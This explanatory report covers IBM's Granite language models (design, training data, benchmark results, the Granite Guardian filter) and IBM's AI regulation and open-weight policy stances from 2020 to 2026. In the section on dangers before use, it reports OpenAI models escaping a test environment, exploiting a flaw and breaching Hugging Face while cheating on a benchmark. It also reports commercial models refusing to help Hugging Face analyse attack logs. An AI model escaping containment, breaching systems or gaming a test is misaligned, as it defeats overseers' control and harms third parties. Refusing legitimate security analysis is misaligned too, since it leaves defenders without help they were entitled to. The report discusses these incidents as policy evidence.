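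The largest 4.0 model, H-Small, is also a mixture of experts. It has 32 billion parameters, some of them divided into specialized blocks, and uses only 9 billion for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the computer has to keep all the blocks loaded. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, H-Small beat every other open-weight model in Stanford's HELM evaluations except Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which is more than 12 times its size.

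Soule and Bergmann attributed most of Granite 4.0's gain in accuracy over its predecessors to better data and training, rather than to the hybrid design. IBM released one small 4.0 model with a conventional attention design, for software that could not yet run hybrids, and even that 3-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed the older Granite 3.3 8B.

### Why IBM went back to dense models

Six months later IBM dropped the hybrid design from its main language models. Granite 4.1 is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, and it has attention in every layer. The 8-billion-parameter version matched or beat H-Small, which has four times as many parameters, on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and software tool use. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* described the simpler design as an advantage for customers who want to adapt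 a model to their own work.

The dense 8B model also appears to have an advantage in memory. Its parameters take about 16 GB at 16-bit precision, against 64 GB for H-Small. If H-Small's cache is about the size of the one in the hybrid column, the dense model needs less total memory until the third book-length document. Many customers will never reach that point, but a company running hundreds of long sessions on one machine would save a meaningful amount of memory with H-Small.

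A model can also accept a long document but use it poorly. On RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts, the untuned 8B model's score fell from 83.6 at 32,000 tokens to 73.0 at 128,000, and the 3B model's fell from 75.0 to 58.0.

IBM trained the 4.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. In the first phase, 59 percent of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 20 percent was code. A shorter second phase raised the share of mathematics from 7 to 35 percent. Later phases used less text, but of higher quality, and the last one added books and whole code repositories to prepare the larger models for long documents. The team then trained the models on 4.1 million example conversations. Another language model had graded the answers, and automatic rules had removed any with invented facts or wrong calculations.

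The final step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes its better attempts more likely. Granite wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training reinforced or discouraged each one according to how it compared with the other 15. The team did this in stages because improving one skill can weaken another. A stage meant to make the models more helpful in conversation raised their scores on a chat test by about 19 points but lowered their mathematics scores. A later stage on mathematics alone raised those scores above their level before the drop.

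### Reasoning in Granite 4.2

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which tends to improve results on hard problems but takes more time and computation. Granite 3.2 let users turn reasoning on or off within one model, as TechPowerUp reported. For 4.0, IBM decided to train separate models for following instructions and for reasoning, because each did its job better that way. Granite 4.2, released on August 25, 2026, combined them again. IBM's *Granite 4.2* lists three settings: full reasoning, which is the default, brief reasoning for simple questions, and no reasoning.

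IBM trained all three sizes with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, coding and tool use. A program checks the results of some tasks, for example by running the code, and a second model judges the quality of others. IBM then trained the 8B and 30B models on longer tasks, including fixing software, working in a command-line terminal and searching for information, according to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*. The announcement describes the models as built on Granite 4.0, but IntuitionLabs traced them through IBM's model cards to the 4.1 base models, which better fits their dense design.

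The results improved greatly within four months. The table gives percentage scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs in open-source software).

| Size | GPQA, 4.1 | GPQA, 4.2 | MMLU-Pro, 4.1 | MMLU-Pro, 4.2 | SWE-bench Verified, 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 31.7 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 67.8 | not reported |
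| 8B | 42.0 | 64.1 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 47.7 |
| 30B | 45.8 | 66.4 | 64.1 | 77.6 | 57.0 |

The new 3B model outscored the old 30B model on both tests they share. One drawback is that it writes more text for each answer, and IBM had promoted 4.1 a few months earlier partly because it avoided this. On version 4 of the Berkeley tool-use test, the 3B model scored higher than the 8B model, 52.4 to 50.3, even though only the 8B model had the extra training on longer tasks.

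Granite does less well against its rivals. Van Weelie (2026) reported in *IBM releases Granite 4.2* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, though slightly smaller than the largest Granite model, outscores it on most published coding tests, and that a review in The New Stack reached the same conclusion. Qwen3.8-27B and two similarly sized competitors, from Meta and Google, also accept images, while Granite 4.2 handles only text. Van Weelie, who works for a consultancy, thought the reasons to choose Granite were its license, IBM's detailed account of its training and the 3B version for small devices.

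Small models also retain fewer facts from training. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 4.1 models answered 4 to 7 percent correctly. They are better suited to working with documents a customer supplies than to answering from memory.

### Speech, vision and what people download

IBM started its 5.0 series with two speech models, Granite Speech 5.0, released alongside 4.2. They have 470 million parameters and, unlike earlier Granite speech models, contain no language model. On one high-end processor they can transcribe more than three hours of recordings in a second, about twice as fast as the previous leaders on a public ranking. The version that companies may use commercially gets 5.00 percent of words wrong on short English recordings, and a non-commercial version, trained on restricted data, gets 4.85 percent wrong. Clinicians at Australia's Royal Flying Doctor Service were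 already using an earlier Granite speech model to dictate notes over aircraft noise.

Granite Vision 5.0, with 4 billion parameters, reads tables, charts and forms. Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026) reported on December 2 that a compressed version would run on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory. Granite 4.2 was then still IBM's newest family of language models.

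Many users seem to run Granite on their own computers. IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed about 830,000 downloads of the GGUF versions and about 130,000 of the standard versions. GGUF is a file format popular for personal computers. Automated systems can download the same file many times, so these figures are not counts of users.

### What IBM discloses and what the certificate covers

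IBM has published more about how it trained Granite than most developers publish about their own models. For Granite 4.0 it named several of the main datasets, including DataComp-LM, GneissWeb and Wikipedia, and for 4.1 it gave the approximate data mix in each training phase. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies on 100 points of disclosure. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, when the average was 40. The index measures only what a company discloses, so a high score is not evidence that its models are good or safe.

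IBM also describes the data as "ethically acquired", which is harder to assess. Common Crawl collects web pages automatically, so the phrase cannot mean that every author agreed. IBM offers to cover customers, without a limit, against claims that Granite's output infringes intellectual property, but only for output generated on watsonx.ai. A company that downloads the model for free and runs it elsewhere is not covered.

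In 2025 Granite became the first open family of language models certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Outside auditors spent months examining how IBM develops AI. The standard concerns whether a company has and follows procedures for tasks such as assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. It does not set a minimum score on any test of accuracy or safety, so a certified company can still release a model that makes mistakes. Certification may still help a bank whose auditors want to know how its suppliers work. IBM also signs its model files cryptographically so that users can check that nobody has altered them, and has offered up to $100,000 to outsiders who find ways around the models' safeguards.

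Granite Guardian is a separate model that checks the inputs and outputs of language models from any company. A developer can use it to screen each question before a chatbot receives it and each answer before the user sees it. It flags hateful or biased language, attempts to get around safety rules, and answers that the supplied documents do not support. Its categories include risks from the AI Risk Atlas. The developer decides what happens to a flagged answer. The 4.1 version is a modified Granite 4.1 8B, so using it requires running a second model, which can also make mistakes.

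### Krishna's forecasts

Krishna told Millward that he expects AI to raise productivity by 30 to 40 percent in general and by 10 to 20 times in extreme cases. He also thinks it will remain too risky for financial transactions that need 99.9999 percent accuracy, or one error in a million.

He has been much more doubtful about the largest investments. On The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in late 2025, he estimated that equipping a one-gigawatt data center costs about $80 billion. Companies had announced plans for roughly 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion at that rate. He said they would need about $800 billion a year in profit just to pay the interest, and he saw no way for them to earn it at current costs.

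The calculation assumes that companies build everything they announce and pay about 10 percent annual interest. If they built half of it at 5 percent, the interest would be $200 billion. But interest excludes the cost of replacing the chips, which Krishna expected to last about five years. A year later, Krishna (2026), in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna*, wrote that in 2026 the world would for the first time spend more on running AI than on training it. That weakens the view that a few companies are spending ahead of demand, since systems cost money to run mainly when people use them. It does not show whether data center owners will make a profit.

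In the same interview he put the chance that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, at between zero and 1 percent. He expected that to take a further breakthrough, perhaps one that combines language models with stored, structured knowledge. Results he reported in 2026 make that estimate harder to defend. In one IBM test, AI agents designed hardware for correcting errors in quantum computers, and the best design ran 204 times as fast as the starting point. But this was one well-defined engineering task, and someone who shares his doubts could reasonably say it reveals little about general ability.

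### The case against rationing, and IBM's AI revenue

In a November 2026 article, Krishna criticized companies that had started to limit their employees' use of AI because of the cost, calling such rationing "a slow way to lose". He agreed that a company should choose three or four projects instead of a hundred, but argued that it should then fund them fully.

His alternative was to make AI cheaper to run. Coding agents read about 600 words for every word they write, and they have already read most of it. IBM, Red Hat and Google helped build llm-d, free software that keeps the attention cache from earlier requests and sends each new request to a machine that already holds the relevant part. On IBM's systems, 98 percent of what the agents needed was already in the cache. Together with other improvements, this let the same hardware do seven times as much work.

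He also recommended using cheaper models where they are good enough. The 204-fold speedup came from another company's proprietary model and cost $299, while an open-weight model achieved a 52-fold speedup for $26. The proprietary model's design was about four times as fast but cost more than eleven times as much. Krishna would use the cheap model to explore hundreds of early ideas and pay for the proprietary one to finish the chip.

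The argument suits IBM, which sells the software that would decide which model does which job. But the example does not favor open models, and Krishna named neither model, so it does not promote Granite. IBM also depends on other companies' models in its own products. In October 2025 it announced that it would build Anthropic's Claude into some of its software, beginning with a programming tool that became IBM Bob. LeMagIT's *IDE agentique : IBM Bob s'invite sur site* (2026) reported that IBM was by then also offering Bob for customers' own machines, because its most heavily regulated customers could not rely only on models in the cloud.

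IBM reported in the first quarter of 2026 that its AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue, and it gave no new figure in July. Annual recurring revenue is an estimate of what current subscriptions and similar contracts would bring in over a year. IBM also reported more than $1.5 billion for AI platforms, agents and assistants. It had previously reported a "book of business" that added up software sales and signed consulting contracts since 2023, so the new numbers cannot be compared with the old ones. The new numbers also don't show how much Granite earns. Anyone can download the models for free, and a customer who uses Claude through an IBM product may add to IBM's AI revenue without using Granite.

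## IBM's positions on regulation and open models, 2020 to 2026

IBM has argued since 2020 for what it calls precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI according to their risk instead of rules for the technology itself. Since 2023 it has also campaigned for open-weight models. The two positions are consistent, because a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over what people do with them and so has good reason to prefer laws that bind those who deploy the model.

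### The 2020 proposal

Ginni Rometty pushed for business to help government write rules against biased AI, according to *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020). She presented the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020, together with a new in-house think tank, the IBM Policy Lab, CIO Dive reported.

The lab's directors, Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, wrote IBM's paper. They distinguished providers, which contribute research and tools, from owners, which train or run the systems in commercial use. A company could be both. Under their proposal, each company would first estimate how much harm the intended use could do, how automated the system was and how heavily its user would rely on it. High-risk uses would need a detailed assessment that others could audit, and low-risk uses would need only a quick one. Companies would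 also appoint a lead AI ethics official, disclose their use of AI where it mattered, explain significant recommendations and test for bias before and after sale.

Hagemann and Leclerc asked for fewer new laws than this list suggests. They thought governments could use shared standards to encourage testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", and could give companies that met the standards some protection from liability.

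### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Christina Montgomery took the proposal to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. In her written testimony, Montgomery compared AI to a wrench. A worker can use one to assemble a desk or an airplane, and the rules for desks and airplanes depend on what those products are for, not on the wrench. She asked Congress for four things:

- **Rules graded by risk.** A chatbot that recommends restaurants needs less regulation than a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or jobs.
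- **Defined high-risk uses.** Companies should know in advance which requirements will apply to a product.
- **Disclosure.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a person instead.
- **Impact assessments.** Companies should have to show how their higher-risk systems perform on tests for bias, and those that deploy such systems should keep testing them.

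Her disclosure proposals included requiring developers to publish technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. This requirement would apply however the model was used, so her scheme did not regulate only uses.

She also rejected the six-month pause in AI development that signatories of an open letter had called for that March. She wrote that AI could not be "another era of move fast and break things", but that the existing systems were "within our control".

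Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified beside her and called for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Models would have to pass safety tests, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman said a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training would be easiest, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Less capable models, including open ones, would be exempt.

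Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether the country should have an agency for AI. "I don't think so," she said. When he asked whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes." Senator Chris Coons objected that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Later, Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized, nimble agency, and she said "absolutely." But when he pressed her to encourage Congress to design one, she spoke only of making sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

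She explained her position more clearly the following week in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill. She argued that a new agency would take years to set up and would know nothing about railroads, while the Federal Railroad Administration already understands them. She said Congress should make "every agency an AI agency" by paying for expertise at existing regulators and creating a center to advise them. Her plan answered Coons on expertise, but for legal powers it depended partly on a new national law about consequential decisions made with AI. By May 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

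### One model under both schemes

Suppose a developer releases a general language model, a software company builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

| Stage | Montgomery's proposals | Altman's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model | Publish information on training data and performance | Above the threshold: pass safety tests and an outside audit, and obtain a license |
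| Software company builds the ranking tool | Assess the tool's impact and test it for bias | No duty specific to hiring |
| Employer uses the tool | Tell applicants about it and keep testing it | No duty specific to hiring |

If the tool ranked women below equally qualified men, Montgomery's assessments would have a good chance of revealing it. Altman's license tests would be unlikely to, because they are designed to detect other dangers, and a model below the threshold would not need a license.

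Someone might also ask the same model how to make a virus more infectious. Altman's tests could reveal before release that the model was able to help. Montgomery's scheme would do little to prevent this, because a person planning a biological attack would not carry out an impact assessment. The two schemes address different dangers, and a country could adopt both. Altman told the senators that licensing was for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do in 2023.

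IBM had a commercial interest in its proposal, because it sells watsonx.governance to companies that would have to carry out risk assessments. A licensing system would have favored OpenAI over start-ups, which could less easily afford the tests. Both proposals should still be judged by whether they would prevent harm.

### Dangers that come before any use

Senator Mazie Hirono raised the main objection to IBM's approach at the hearing. She said the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, and she did not see how a law based on uses would distinguish between those uses. The problem is greatest for general models, which may have dangerous abilities before anyone has decided what to use them for.

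Montgomery had anticipated this in her testimony. She wrote that regulating AI "in a vacuum" would be a "serious error", because rules on applications keep working when the technology changes and hold whoever causes harm to account. In her article for The Hill, she added that the risk to society arises where people come into contact with AI. This is convincing for hiring, since a biased model harms applicants only when someone uses it to judge them, but less so for an engineered disease, where punishing the culprit would not undo the damage.

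An incident in July 2026 is also hard to fit into her account. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The harm came from a test, not from a product a customer was using. IBM could reply that testing is a use that the law could classify as high-risk. But a rule for testing powerful models would in practice apply to the few companies that develop them, which is close to what Altman wanted.

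By then IBM had accepted one kind of check on models themselves. The US government was reviewing models from Google, Microsoft and other companies for national security risks, and in May 2026 Krishna said this was fine as long as each review took "a few days or a few weeks", according to PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Calls for AI Regulation That Protects Innovation* (2026). He wanted a "Goldilocks" amount of regulation and said that existing rules for banking, health care and telecommunications already covered AI in those industries. Like Montgomery, he relied on industry regulators, but the security reviews depart from her wrench analogy because they inspect the models directly.

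### The AI Alliance and the 2026 letter

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 other organizations, including universities, NASA and the physics laboratory CERN, to promote open AI development. The alliance has since lobbied against state laws that it believes would burden developers of open models.

IBM, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the 25 organizations listed on Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24. Google and OpenAI added their names within days, although they mostly sell closed models. By September the letter had more than 250 signatories, according to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026). At the time, the US government was debating how to respond to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models.

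On economics, the signatories argued that open weights let a hospital or a small company build on an advanced model without training one. Customers can choose a cheaper model for easy tasks, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, they said, and competition between developers should then lower prices. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, and wanted narrower legal remedies for unlawfully extracting value from a closed model.

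In their security case, they conceded that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders nevertheless need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer missed. They added that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

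The breach at Hugging Face supports the point about defenders. The company tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused because of security concerns, so it used open models that it could run itself.

The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker. Developers can publish a fix for a flaw in an open-source program, and users have good reason to install it. If an open model turns out to help write malware, its developer can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, has made a similar argument about increasingly capable open models, whose developers cannot revoke or update downloaded copies.

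Evidence from later in 2026 supports both sides. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models and others bought illicitly resold access to models, so keeping weights secret would not have stopped them all. The agency also said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

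Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* how far open models trail the best closed ones in that field. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a dangerous hacking ability about half a year after it appears in a closed model with safeguards, which gives defenders that long to prepare. Restricting American open models would lengthen the delay only if Chinese developers also held back. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026) reported that Krishna put China about six months ahead in open-weight models.

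Slater, writing in support of openness, proposed that each party's legal duties should depend on what it knows and controls. Under this principle, a developer that releases open weights would not have to monitor every later use, because it cannot. But the developer does control whether to release the model and can test its capabilities beforehand, so the principle also supports a duty to test the most capable models before release. That duty matters more for open models than for closed ones because an open release is permanent.

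Krishna expects open-weight models to process 80 percent of all tokens within three to five years. He has estimated that they cost 10 to 25 percent as much per token as a frontier model, according to *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*. IBM would profit from wider use of open-weight models because it sells software and consulting to companies that run them, while Anthropic earns its money from closed models. Each company's position matches its business interests, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully but doesn't show which company is right.

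### State laws in California and New York

In 2024, the disagreement over whether to regulate models or their uses extended to a specific bill, California's SB 1047. The bill would have placed obligations on developers of the most powerful models to prevent catastrophes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The AI Alliance supported a veto, saying the bill would burden open-source development and leave start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

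The open-source complaint had some basis. Brookings noted in an analysis that under the May 2024 version of the bill, a company could alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. Brookings also found that opponents had spread false claims, including about which developers the bill covered.

California's next AI bill, SB 53, focused on transparency. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. These duties resemble the developer disclosures that Montgomery requested in 2023, but IBM prefers a single federal law to any state version.

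The original version of New York's RAISE Act went further. It would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, test for extreme risks and hold back a model with a catastrophic flaw until they had fixed it. In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), parents who urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill stressed that it covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

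The AI Alliance (2025) called the obligations "unworkable" and dismissed the safety protocols as "busy work". It told legislators that developers of open models could not foresee every misuse, and that the bill would amount to a ban on releasing large open models in New York. It also objected to defining the covered models by the computation used to train them, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. The gains of the smallest Granite model between versions 4.1 and 4.2 support this objection. However, developers can measure computation before release, and a threshold spares small companies from having to prove that their models are harmless.

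According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, the Alliance also ran advertisements against the bill, and Hochul signed a rewritten version much more favorable to technology companies. That version takes effect in January 2027. The Alliance's statements are not IBM's alone, but IBM co-founded it and remained a member.

IBM's own models were never close to the limit. All three bills drew their main line at 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a dense model at six operations per parameter per token. For the largest Granite 4.1 model, that gives

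6 × 30 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about one thirty-seventh of the threshold. IBM's commercial interest was therefore mostly indirect. If Meta or another developer stopped releasing large open models, IBM and its customers would have fewer to choose from.

### Whether the position has moved

Krishna seeks political advice from Gary Cohn, IBM's vice chairman, who directed the National Economic Council in Donald Trump's first term. Krishna told Axios in October 2025 that he wanted Cohn in the room for important decisions (*IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*), and the two speak almost daily. Jonathan Adashek, the chief global affairs officer, runs public affairs and leads IBM's outside work on AI and open source, according to the IBM page *Jonathan H. Adashek*.

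In the same interview, Krishna said he was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed. He said IBM favored federal legislation. But when the reporters asked what that legislation should contain, he pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection, which he thought could already stop much deliberate misuse.

His opposition to state laws repeated an earlier IBM position. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), IBM had already asked Congress to override state laws on the same subjects. It also wanted agencies to enforce the new rules, without giving individuals a right to sue, and saw no need for a new liability framework. A single national standard and fewer lawsuits would save IBM and its customers money, though the standard could also protect people in states without an AI law.

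The change is in what IBM wanted in return. In 2023 Montgomery proposed to Congress that national duties, including impact assessments, replace state ones. IBM's *Government and Regulatory Affairs*, a policy agenda apparently written in 2024, still called for regular audits of algorithms and public reporting on their effects. A moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting those duties in their place. The laws Krishna listed do not replace those duties either, because fraud laws apply to people who mean to deceive, while an employer can use a biased hiring tool unknowingly. Krishna did not mention the 2023 proposals, but he was answering questions in an interview, not setting out a full program, and IBM may still support them.

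Krishna also welcomed President Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026. In a short post, *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) said that securing AI and open-source software was essential to trust and American leadership, and offered IBM's help. He did not single out any provision of the order.

Krishna's tone on Europe has changed the most. In 2023 Montgomery told senators that the idea behind the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk, was "very consistent" with precision regulation. In August 2025 IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In November 2026 Krishna said that Europe regulates "so hard that innovation becomes hard" and that over-regulation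 had left "no ecosystem at all" there, according to IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026).

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Montgomery praised the draft law's approach to risky uses, but the final Act added duties for makers of general-purpose models, which IBM's principle opposes. Signing the code helps a company comply with the Act, whether or not it likes the Act. But Krishna exaggerated in his claim about the ecosystem, since Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had signed the July letter alongside IBM.
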